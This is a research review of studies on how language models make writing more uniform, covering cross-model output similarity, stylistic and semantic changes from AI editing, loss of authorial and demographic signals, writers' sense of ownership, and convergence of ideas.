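If each company's model repeated itself but differed from the others, people could restore variety by using different models. In their 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett tested this with 22 models and 102 people. The three tests were listing creative uses for objects such as a fork, writing a chain of associated words, and naming ten unrelated nouns. For the main comparison, they kept only seven models, each from a different developer, and measured the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between respondents' answers.

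| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were much more alike than the human answers on every test, although individually they were about as original. Format explains some of the difference. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the gap on the first test shrank from 0.28 to 0.14. On a longer version of that test, five Llama models were hardly more alike (0.441) than models from different developers (0.445), so switching to another company's model would have added almost no variety.

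Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) covers more realistic requests and over 70 models, but has no human comparison group. In its best-known example, 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times, and the paper reports that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. For each request, the researchers found that the 50 most similar answers among all 1,250 came from about eight models. That number would be one if each model's answers were distinct from the other models' answers, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

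*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Artificial Hivemind study used a baseline that was too low. The study treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared its results with answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original baseline suggests.

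Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the metaphors. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The two-cluster description was wrong, but if anything it understated how concentrated the answers were. However, time was an unusually uniform topic. Across twelve topics and 15 newer models, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

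People also compare time to a river, so even 90% doesn't prove that models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett had the same concern about their online participants, so they compared the participants' answers with data from before chatbots were common and found broadly similar variety. Their study is better evidence that models are more alike than people, although listing uses for a fork is very different from writing an essay.

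Models still have their own recognisable styles. Reinhart and colleagues' classifier rarely confused GPT-4o with Llama, and *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six models formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional plot. This is compatible with the other results, because a classifier can use small but consistent habits to tell apart two models that suggest the same uses for a fork. For instance, GPT-4o joins clauses with "and" less often than people do, while Llama does it more often.

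### Are newer models more varied?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the creative-uses test and 100 open-ended requests from real users to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared models that different companies released at around the same time. On the creative-uses test, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On the real requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different selections of models, and the trend was downward every time.

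They collected only one answer per model to each request and did not hold length constant. If newer models list more uses for each object, their lists will overlap more even if the individual ideas are just as varied. Wordiness alone probably doesn't explain the fall, since a prompt that produced wordier answers in Wenger and Kenett's study lowered the distance only from 0.459 to 0.427. The small change on real requests is the better guide to everyday writing, and it suggests that models from different companies have become slightly more alike.

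Individual models don't seem to have become less repetitive either. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the 15 newer models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, for metaphors, answers from the same model on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.805. *Artificial Hivemind* had reported averages above 0.8 in 79% of cases, although with different requests.

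## What happens when a model edits a finished draft?

A draft gives a model much more to work from than a short request does, and each writer's draft contains different facts, sentences and opinions. Edited texts should therefore stay more varied than texts a model writes from scratch. In experiments, however, editing still usually makes texts more alike in style, and researchers disagree about whether it also changes their meaning.

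### How much the spread shrinks

For *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 1,000 abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, all from before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote the texts under 12 instructions. The main results cover two of these, one simply to rephrase the text and the other to rewrite it with the best syntax and grammar "and other revisions that are necessary". The table shows how rewriting changed the variance of the texts' complexity scores, which combine vocabulary and sentence structure.

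| Model | Instruction | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro | Grammar | −18% | −24% |

The variance fell in 11 of the 12 cases, and ten of the falls were statistically significant. Sourati and colleagues say the significant falls ranged from 21% to 50%, although their figures include a significant fall of 18%.

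The exception was Llama 3, which raised the variance of the abstracts from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when given the grammar instruction. The rise was just short of significance on Levene's test (p = 0.066), but the 95% confidence interval from resampling the texts 10,000 times did not include a change of zero. The rise is probably real, so editing doesn't always narrow style, even with a model that halved the variance of the stories when asked to rephrase them.

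Several parts of the complexity score depend on text length. If the models also made the texts more similar in length, that would explain some of the narrowing. The three models are old, so the result needs to be checked on newer ones.

Van Nuenen asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve each of 300 personal stories while preserving its meaning. For each of his 13 main style measures, all three models shifted the stories in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and commas rose from about 8 to 13 per text. The share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The changes were about as large when he asked the models to "rewrite" the stories instead of improving them.

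The rewrites also varied less than the original stories on most of a wider set of 58 style features: 78% of them for Claude, 74% for Gemini and 60% for GPT-5.4. Across all the features, Claude's rewrites were on average 9% closer to their centre than the original stories were to theirs. Variance depends on squared distance, so if every distance shrank by 9%, the variance would fall by about 17%, which is close to the smaller falls that Sourati and colleagues found.

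Part of the reason is that the models changed speech-like stories the most. The drop in contractions had an effect size of 1.15 (0.8 counts as large) for transcripts of spoken stories, 0.53 for Reddit posts, and only 0.11 for written recollections, which had fewer contractions to begin with. Removing contractions mainly from the informal stories makes them more like the formal ones.

Van Nuenen's most striking result is weaker evidence of narrowing than it looks. He compared each rewrite with all 300 originals and checked whether the closest one in style was its own source. For Claude and Gemini, it almost never was. But this can happen when a model shifts everyone's style in the same way, without making writers more alike. If a model adds five words to everyone's average sentence, a writer who averaged 12 words now looks most like someone who originally averaged 17, although the two are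 still five words apart. Subtracting the average shift from every rewrite before matching would show how much individual style survived.

### What models do to an argument

A model has more chances to alter the substance of an opinion essay than of a personal story. Abdulhai and colleagues used ArgRewrite-v2, a collection of essays in which 86 university students argued for or against self-driving cars. In 2021 an expert commented on each student's first draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku.

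The researchers gave the models five types of instruction: general revision, minimal edits, grammar, completion and expansion. They measured how much the wording changed using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of each draft and its revision. The students' own revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3. Claude's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of gpt-5-mini's scored above 0.7.

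General revision also changed the grammar and tone of the essays:

- Adjectives became 57% to 90% more common, depending on the model.
- Pronouns became 40% to 60% rarer.
- Words with positive associations rose by 37% to 54%, and words with negative associations by 24% to 38%.

The students typically changed each of these by less than 5%. Positive and negative words both increased, so the models seem to have made the essays more emphatic in general, not just more cheerful.

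In plots of the essays' embeddings, the models moved the essays in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essay. GPT-5-mini moved them furthest and Claude least. The evidence that the essays also moved closer together is weaker, because it comes mainly from these two-dimensional plots.

In one of the study's examples, a student listed four arguments for self-driving cars and four against, then concluded in favour of them. When gpt-5-mini did a general revision of the essay, it kept the four advantages but replaced the objections with a remark that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. Another student mentioned *Back to the Future*, and gemini-2.5-flash replaced the reference with a phrase about "futuristic fiction".

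The most worrying example came from the grammar instruction. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also removed the "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which no longer follows from the reason given.

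All 86 essays are about one topic, so the common direction could partly reflect how models write about self-driving cars or new technology. The three models are also small, cheap versions of their companies' products, and larger ones might edit an argument more carefully. Van Nuenen's results suggest that larger models would still change the style a lot, since his three models were among their companies' best in early 2026.

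### Rephrasing tools and language models

People revised their writing with programs such as Grammarly before they used chatbots. *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity* (Wang and Spitz, 2025) compared four of these programs with six language models. The researchers collected 819 paragraphs of eight kinds, including fiction, news, speeches and instruction manuals, mostly written before 2010. One researcher pasted each paragraph into each program and accepted every suggestion, taking the first when there was a choice. The language models rephrased the same paragraphs under five differently worded prompts.

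The table shows the change in the number of distinct words across the whole collection and the average cosine similarity between each paragraph and its new version.

| Tool or model | Change in vocabulary | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | −0.7% | 0.99 |
| Wordtune | −7.2% | 0.95 |
| Quillbot | −2.8% | 0.94 |
| Rephrase | +0.6% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | −2.4% | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek | +4.8% | 0.92 |
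| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.5% | 0.91 |
| Aya-23 | −19.9% | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −28.9% | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | −18.4% | 0.87 |

Grammarly changed the least. On average, 90% of the words that appeared in either version of a paragraph appeared in both, excluding very common words. The figure was 71% for Wordtune and below 60% for every other program. Rephrase, one of the older tools, changed paragraphs more than GPT-4o mini did. How freely a program rewrites seems to matter more than whether people call it a writing assistant or a chatbot.

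The three small open models cut the vocabulary sharply. Some of this loss probably comes from shorter texts, since Aya-23 shortened paragraphs by about 25% on average. Gemini and DeepSeek increased the vocabulary, which suggests that rewriting by a language model doesn't always reduce a collection's vocabulary.

However, Gemini increased vocabulary much more within some kinds of text than across the whole collection. It added 16% in speeches, 14% in fiction and 13% in interviews, but only 4.5% overall. Many of the words it added to one kind of text must therefore have appeared in other kinds too, so a speech can gain new words and still become more like a news article.

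Wang and Spitz also found that most of the language models spread out the embeddings of the words in a text, which they interpret as greater variety of meaning. They measured this within each paragraph, so the result doesn't show that the paragraphs became less alike.

### Does editing preserve meaning?

Sourati and colleagues concluded that rewriting preserved the core content of the texts they studied, and van Nuenen reached a similar conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that models significantly change a text's meaning, even when asked only to correct grammar. These conclusions conflict much less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things, gave different instructions and used different kinds of text.

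The evidence that edits preserve meaning is mostly too coarse to detect a change in one claim. Sourati and colleagues relied on an embedding model that gives high scores even to unrelated texts. The supporting human ratings came from four of the paper's authors, and even the top rating allowed for minor differences. These checks can show that a story is still about a prisoner tied to a chair, but not that every detail survived. In the paper's example, when asked to be more concise, GPT-3.5 left out the prisoner's wrists and ankles and the fact that the straps were leather.

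Much of what Abdulhai and colleagues measured is wording, which an editor can replace almost entirely while keeping the meaning. Their embeddings capture style as well as content, and van Nuenen's results show how much a model can change style, so the essays probably moved in the same direction partly because their style changed.

An edited essay can score as very similar to the original even when an important part of its meaning has changed. The sentence about perks and cons is a small part of the student's essay, so reversing its meaning would probably barely lower the score. But it may be the most important sentence for a reader who wants to know what the student thinks.

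Van Nuenen's stories show subtler changes of this kind. The edited versions were very similar to the originals, but they used fewer words that give reasons, such as "because" and "therefore", and more abstract nouns and phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back". In one story, the narrator messages a stranger who seems unhappy, and afterwards feels "the purest form of happiness" at having made someone's day better. Claude's version keeps the events but changes the narrator's account of their feelings, adding that they felt "not proud, not accomplished".

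The instructions explain another part of the conflict. Abdulhai and colleagues report large changes even from "minimal" edits, but the prompt for these edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which is an instruction to rewrite the whole essay at about the same length. Claude changed the wording more under this prompt (an average divergence of 0.57) than under the general revision prompt (0.48). The completion and expansion prompts required new material, so new content in those essays does not show that the model misunderstood its task.

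The grammar prompt did ask for a limited edit, but in the main experiment it came with the expert's comments, which could concern claims, evidence and reasoning. The model therefore had an instruction to correct the grammar and a list of reasons to change the argument. When the researchers left out the comments, the grammar edits moved the essays much less:

| Model | Movement without comments | Movement with comments |
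|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.013 | 0.042 |

So about two-thirds of the movement depended on the comments. The reversed claim about perks and cons may have been a clumsy response to one of those comments.

The students had the same comments and changed their essays far less, but a student may ignore half of an expert's suggestions because acting on them is hard work. A model that acts on all of them will change more, and some of those changes may be what the expert wanted. The comparison shows that models and students revise differently, but not whose revisions followed the comments better.

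When asked for general revisions without any comments, the models still moved the essays a long way in a common direction, and they increased emotional language more than they did with comments. The finding that models pull essays towards a style of their own therefore still holds for general revisions.

The type of text also matters. In Wang and Spitz's comparison, the language models' versions of academic paragraphs had an average similarity of 0.94 to the originals, compared with 0.87 for speeches and 0.85 for interviews. Sourati and colleagues rewrote texts that included research abstracts, which are already formal and leave a model less to change. Their human raters saw only stories, and a reader checking whether a story keeps the same information will mostly look at the events. In an opinion essay, the meaning also includes how strongly the writer makes a claim and how much space the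 objections get.

This evidence suggests that a model usually keeps the topic, the events and most of the information, but often changes the emphasis, the degree of certainty and the reasons given. It can also remove clues to the author's age or personality, as Sourati and colleagues found in other texts. Nobody knows how often an edit reverses a claim. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they support this with selected examples, not a count.

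None of these studies included the most direct test, which would be to ask the writers whether the edited drafts still said what they meant. Researchers could also list the claims in each draft and have people check which ones the edited version kept, weakened, dropped or reversed, without telling them who had edited it.

### Which instructions do the least damage?

A request to correct the grammar, without any other comments, changed the essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' study the least. Measured with a second embedding model, these edits moved the essays by 0.04 with gemini-2.5-flash and 0.05 with gpt-5-mini. The "minimal" prompt, also without comments, moved them by 0.35 and 0.24, respectively.

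The results of Sourati and colleagues point the same way, though less clearly. The grammar instruction narrowed the texts less than the rephrasing instruction in five of six comparisons, but one of those five differences was tiny. The grammar instruction also invited any other necessary revisions, so a stricter one might have narrowed the texts even less.

In van Nuenen's study, asking models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change in style by only 32%. The instruction limited what the models added more than what they removed. For example, it reduced the change in emotional words by about 55%, but the change in first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%.

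With the same instruction, Claude changed the average story less but made the stories more alike. It reduced the variance of 95% of the style features, compared with 78% without the instruction, and its rewrites were 16% closer to their centre than the originals, compared with 9%. Van Nuenen suggests that mentioning voice may draw the model's attention to the features it then standardises, but he did not test this. The instruction had almost no effect on how alike the stories became with GPT-5.4, and only a small effect with Gemini.

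Choosing a different model can matter more than changing the instruction. When van Nuenen simply asked GPT-5.4 for an improvement, the average effect on style was 0.60. When he asked Claude and Gemini to preserve the author's voice, the average effects were still larger, at 0.93 and 0.97. This ranking may not hold for later versions or other kinds of text.

A writer who wants to keep a draft largely intact should therefore ask for corrections instead of a rewrite, and leave any comments on the argument out of that request. Asking the model to correct the errors and change nothing else would be even safer, but none of the four studies tested this.

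## Can a writer's own voice survive, and do writers notice its loss?

A rewrite can keep a text's meaning and still remove most of the habits that identify its writer. Grammar corrections remove far fewer of them. People who start from a model's draft can put some of their own style back, but they don't seem to notice how much of the model's style remains.

### Can software still recognise the writer?

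*The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) tested whether software could identify who wrote blog posts, work emails and news articles after a model had rewritten them for clarity and professionalism. All the texts were originally written before generative AI. The software used a style embedding called LUAR to build a profile of each author from their other texts, then matched each test text to the nearest profile. The table shows how often it picked the right author.

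| Texts | Authors | By guessing | Original texts | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 50 | 2% | 82% | 15% |
| Work emails | 20 | 5% | 71% | 19% |
| News articles | 25 | 4% | 71% | 70% |

The blog and email writers lost most of what had made them recognisable. The journalists remained recognisable only because each covered a particular subject, which the rewrite left in place. When the researchers compared only function words, such as "of" and "but", the journalists also became harder to identify after the rewrite.

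These figures come from a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash caused similar losses of 52 to 61 percentage points on the blogs and emails. A grammar checker that doesn't generate new text caused a loss of only 15 points. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice didn't help much, as in van Nuenen's study.

Like van Nuenen's matching test, the table probably overstates how much individual style disappeared. The profiles came from unedited writing, so a shift in everyone's style can break the match. Profiles built from each author's rewritten texts might work much better. But the researchers also found that the rewritten texts were harder to tell apart, so the rewriting did remove some individual style.

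In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every author, but accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off at about 50% as more posts were added. That is still ten times better than guessing, so someone who runs everything through a model becomes harder to recognise but not anonymous.

It can also be hard to tell that a model has edited a text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that a few features, mainly entropy and lexical diversity, separated text generated by eight models from human writing. Style features were much worse at separating human writing from text that a model had only edited. A reader may therefore be unable to tell who wrote a message or that a model helped.

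### Can people put their own style back?

Baumler and colleagues asked 81 people to edit drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini until the drafts sounded like them. Each participant chose six kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a condolence letter. They wrote two texts without the model and edited its drafts for the other four. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

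The researchers measured similarity of style with LUAR. The table gives their main results as effect sizes (g).

| What they compared | Result | g |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts before and after editing | Edited drafts were more like the writer's own unassisted texts | 0.55 |
| Drafts before and after editing | Edited drafts were less like model text | 0.41 |
| Edited drafts with model text and the writer's own texts | Edited drafts were closer to model text | 1.43 |
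| Different people's edited drafts with different people's unassisted texts | Edited drafts were more alike | 1.42 |
| Different people's edited drafts with unedited drafts | Edited drafts were less alike | 0.69 |

Editing moved the drafts toward each writer's own style, but a person's edited text was still closer in style to other people's edited texts than to that person's unassisted writing (g = 1.14).

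Participants' edits moved a draft towards their own style more than towards other people's, and the sameness came from the parts they left alone. One participant replaced "cozy" with "comfortable", and another cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Some switched to British spelling or added religious language to a eulogy. Others introduced clichés that a professional editor would probably have removed. Even apparent typing errors made the texts more like their authors' usual writing.

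The gap between people's edited drafts and their own writing may be smaller than it looks. Participants wrote their unassisted texts for different tasks, and someone's apology may differ in style from their wedding vows even without AI. The researchers also had only two unassisted texts per person. The finding that edited drafts were more alike is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on comparing a person's writing across tasks. But it comes from short drafts by one model, and participants knew that nobody would receive the letters.

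### Do writers notice what is missing?

The participants also rated how well each text captured their style. They gave their edited drafts almost exactly the same ratings as their unassisted texts (g = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.19). They rated the unedited drafts clearly lower, so they weren't simply approving everything. Their ratings of the drafts correlated only weakly with the LUAR scores (0.24), so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

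Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may look for a few well-known signs of AI, such as the dash or the word "delve", and miss the rest. Or the embedding may pick up features that people don't consider part of their style. Someone who cares about sounding warm and plain may not mind if the order of the clauses follows the AI's habits. Only in the first case has the writer overlooked something they would want to change. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could show both kinds of text to people who know the writer well and ask which sounds more like the writer.

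When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 participants chose to edit a model's draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use the draft unedited. Those who preferred to write alone were more concerned about the drafts' lack of originality than about the effort of fixing the style.

People seem to notice when a model has written most of the text. In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without AI. Some professional writers who tried the storytelling tool described in *Fabula* (2026) found the output lacked an "authorial voice", while others felt the text was theirs because they had edited it heavily.

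Complaints about voice are less common in everyday writing. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), 8% of people who wrote about gratitude with AI support raised concerns about authenticity and voice. One found the suggested text "fake and inauthentic" and wanted to write sincerely in their own words.

### What a rewrite hides about the author

Writing also gives clues to what kind of person the author is. Sourati and colleagues tested how well classifiers could predict personal traits from a text before and after GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B or Gemini Pro rewrote it. The classifiers predicted age, gender and party from speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, personality from 2,348 student essays, moral values from the Facebook posts of 2,691 people, and empathy from 711 responses to news stories. Personality, moral values and empathy had been measured with questionnaires that the writers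 filled in.

The researchers trained the classifiers on original texts and applied them to both versions. They report F1, which combines the share of a classifier's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over chance disappeared.

| Trait | F1, original | F1, rewritten | F1 by chance | Advantage lost |
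|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

All the scores stayed above chance, though the score for age was only barely above it. The classifiers were weak to begin with, so a fall of 0.05 to 0.09 removed much of their predictive ability. The empathy result is the least secure, because only 57 people wrote the 711 texts. The researchers also kept only classifiers that had beaten chance on the original texts. Some of those had probably been lucky, which may exaggerate the falls slightly.

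The wrong guesses leaned in particular directions. After GPT-3.5's rewrites, the classifiers more often labelled authors as Democrats (an effect size of 1.35) and as older (1.09). There were smaller shifts towards stronger moral concerns (0.61), lower extraversion (0.52), male authorship (0.37) and lower empathy (0.35), and slight ones towards agreeableness and openness. The pattern was similar with the other two models.

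A Republican's speech may still argue for the same policies after a model polishes it. The classifier has only learned which wording tended to go with which label in the original texts. If younger members of Congress used more contractions and a model removed them, the classifier would predict that the speakers were older, though a human reader might not. The speeches also date from between 1873 and 2017, so some of the wording that the classifier associates with a party may instead reflect the period. The leaning shows that the models changed the wording in a consistent direction, but it is weak evidence that they made anyone sound liberal.

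As in the authorship test, a shift in everyone's wording can cause wrong guesses. A third study by Sourati and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They counted words from psychological dictionaries, such as words for negative emotions, and checked whether the counts still correlated with the writers' traits after GPT-3.5 and the other models had rewritten the texts. Adding the same amount to everyone's count leaves the correlation unchanged, so a weaker correlation means that the counts reveal less about the writers' traits.

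Rewriting weakened some clues about the writer but left others almost unchanged. Men used fewer negative emotion words than women in the original speeches (an effect size of 0.25), but the difference fell to 0.09 after rewriting. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was 0.190 before and 0.199 after, and the one between valuing purity and using religious words went from 0.206 to 0.211.

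Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting selectively erases well-known links between language and personality. But some of the apparent erasure comes from counting a link as lost when it is no longer statistically significant. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns only fell from 0.064 to 0.055, and the one between loyalty and words about friends from 0.075 to 0.060. Both links were already weak, so a small drop was enough to make them non-significant.

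### Traces of a native language

People who write in a second language often carry over habits from their first. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have no articles, for example, and researchers who grew up speaking them tend to use "the" and "a" less often in English. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* ("L1" means first language), Utami and Sasano (2026) tested whether such traces are disappearing from academic English. They trained two classifiers to guess an author's native language from a paper's title and abstract, with eight options that included American and British English separately. They applied the classifiers to 1,200 computational linguistics papers from three periods.

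| Period | Correct guesses, Qwen3-14B | Correct guesses, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 73% | 72% |
| 2016–2022 | 65% | 63% |
| 2023–2025 | 63% | 59% |

Random guessing would give 12.5%. The larger fall came before most researchers had access to chatbots, and the later fall was small enough to be due to chance. Utami and Sasano point out that Google introduced neural machine translation in 2016, which gave researchers much more fluent translations. The timing fits, but topics also changed between the periods, and Utami and Sasano had to estimate each author's native language from names and affiliations.

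The results differed by language. Japanese authors became much harder to identify, with the Qwen classifier's F1 falling from 0.76 to 0.46. The Gemma classifier's score for British English fell from 0.57 to 0.24, mostly because it misclassified British authors as American. Chinese authors stayed about as easy to identify or became easier. Utami and Sasano suggest this might be because Chinese researchers use Chinese models, but they have no data on which tools the authors used.

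To test the effect of language models directly, the researchers had Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o rewrite abstracts from all three periods, using three instructions that ranged from lightly proofreading the text to fully improving its fluency. On the oldest abstracts, F1 fell from about 0.72 to between 0.37 and 0.57. Real abstracts from 2023–2025 scored higher, at about 0.6.

Utami and Sasano call this result an upper bound because a model rewrote every abstract in full. In practice, some researchers don't use a model, and others use one only for a few awkward sentences. But the bound applies to the likely effect of current habits, not to what models can do, because the figure averages over the three instructions and the most intrusive one may well have removed more.

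### Who uses these clues?

Sourati and colleagues describe the clues in people's writing as both useful and risky. Psychologists use them to study personality and to look for signs of depression, suicidal thoughts or cognitive decline. Such signs may become harder to find if patients' messages go through a model first. This worry is reasonable, but the researchers tested personality and values, not diagnoses. Of the links they highlight, the one between neuroticism and negative emotion words is probably the closest to mental health, and it remained after rewriting.

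The same clues can help an employer discriminate or a government identify the writer of an anonymous post. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system that searches for a text's possible authors, then uses a language model to compare their writing, guided by measurements of style. The system needs no additional training, so this kind of search no longer requires much expertise.

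A whistleblower may therefore be glad to have their writing voice removed. But rewriting doesn't reliably protect them, since software could still identify half of the bloggers from enough rewritten posts. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company also receives the original text.

### Feeling like the author, and saying so

Research on who feels like the author of AI-assisted text began before ChatGPT. In a July 2022 experiment reported in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people published postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each person wrote one postcard alone and made three with GPT-3, one by changing up to 30 words of a draft, one by choosing from three drafts and one by accepting the only draft offered. Participants mostly felt that the GPT-3 postcards belonged to the AI, but for each method only six or seven of the 30 mentioned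 the AI when they filled in the author's name. The researchers called this the AI ghostwriter effect.

Whether people credit an AI as an author depends a lot on how they are asked. In a second experiment, 96 people received finished postcards and chose the authors from a list that included the AI. This time, 71 credited it. Slightly more, 79, credited the ghostwriter when they believed it was a person called Sasha. The experiments differed in other ways too, but many people in the first one may not have thought of naming a program as an author.

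Later work confirms that people feel less ownership when a model supplies the words. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email without help, a project proposal with sentence suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from a GPT-4o "coach" called Emma. On a seven-point scale, their sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the email. About 30% of the words in the assisted texts came from the model. People also found the assisted tasks less demanding.

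The unassisted text was always an email, so the kind of text could explain some of the difference. This is less of a concern for the cover letter, because a letter about the writer's own career should, if anything, feel more personal than a business email.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, got suggestions that imitated a sample of their earlier writing. They felt more ownership than the others, by 0.43 points, but also accepted more of the model's text, by about five percentage points. Because of the random assignment, this is better evidence than the comparison with the email. People can feel more like the author while writing less of the text, so their sense of ownership is a poor guide to how much they wrote.

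Writers can also feel more ownership when they put in more work. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) argues that writing longer prompts has this effect, and cites an earlier experiment in which people felt less ownership when AI acted as the writer than when it acted as an editor. With *CoWriter* (2026), a tool that adapts the methods of human co-authors, people found their documents truer to their own voice than with a baseline tool. Independent raters also found the style more human, which gives the writers' impression some support.

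Writers have a reason not to disclose a model's help. In a study of 261 readers, *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers generally thought a writer was less trustworthy, competent and caring once they learned that AI had written the text. The effect was strongest in social and emotional writing, where a personal voice matters most.

Even people who want to be honest may not remember what they wrote. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each one. A chatbot helped with the ideas, the sentences, both or neither. A week later, participants had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

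Participants were most confused about sources when they and the chatbot had both contributed. The odds of correctly remembering an idea's source were 95% lower than for work done entirely alone when the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the person had the idea and the chatbot helped with the sentence. (If someone were right 95% of the time about their own work, odds 95% lower would mean being right about half the time.) Participants also overestimated how well they had done. Switching between many small tasks probably made the sources easier to confuse than in a single long document. Still, it would be better for a journal or court that asks for a declaration months later to have writers keep a record as they work.

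## Do people who share an assistant end up with the same ideas?

People who take ideas from the same model usually end up with more similar ideas than people who think alone. The effect is small on average, and it depends on how much they take from the model and when they ask for help. If someone settles on an idea before asking a model to help explain it, they keep the idea, but the explanation may sound like everyone else's.

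### The first experiments

In 2023, Padmakumar and He hired 38 writers through the freelancing site Upwork to answer questions from a *New York Times* series for students, such as which things are most important to learn at school. The writers produced 100 essays without a model, 100 with GPT-3 (a base model) and 100 with InstructGPT. When a writer pressed the tab key, the model offered five ways to continue the text, and the writer could use one, change it or ignore them all.

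Writers took up a suggestion about 70% of the time with either model, and each model contributed about a third of the text. But only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The average overlap between the key points of essays on the same topic was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The five suggestions in InstructGPT's menu also overlapped almost twice as much as those in GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11). Writers who accept a lot of a model's text therefore converge only if its suggestions are repetitive, and post-training tends to make them so.

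The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate what each writer typed from what the model added. The points InstructGPT contributed were more alike than those from GPT-3, while the writers' own points were equally varied with both models. The five-word phrases people typed themselves were also no more repetitive than those in the essays they wrote alone. The extra similarity came from the model's text, and there was no sign that people's own ideas had moved toward the model's.

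This also helps explain why the overall effect was small. The models supplied about 40% of the key points in a typical essay. If someone picks one point at random from each of two essays, both points come from the model only about 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the model supplied 80% of the points, the figure would be 64%. Doubling a model's share of the ideas roughly quadruples the number of comparisons in which its repetitiveness matters, so results from light users may be a poor guide to heavy ones.

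Doshi and Hauser tested the effect of AI-generated ideas alone. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group got no AI help, one could request a single three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Of the people who could request ideas, 88% asked for at least one.

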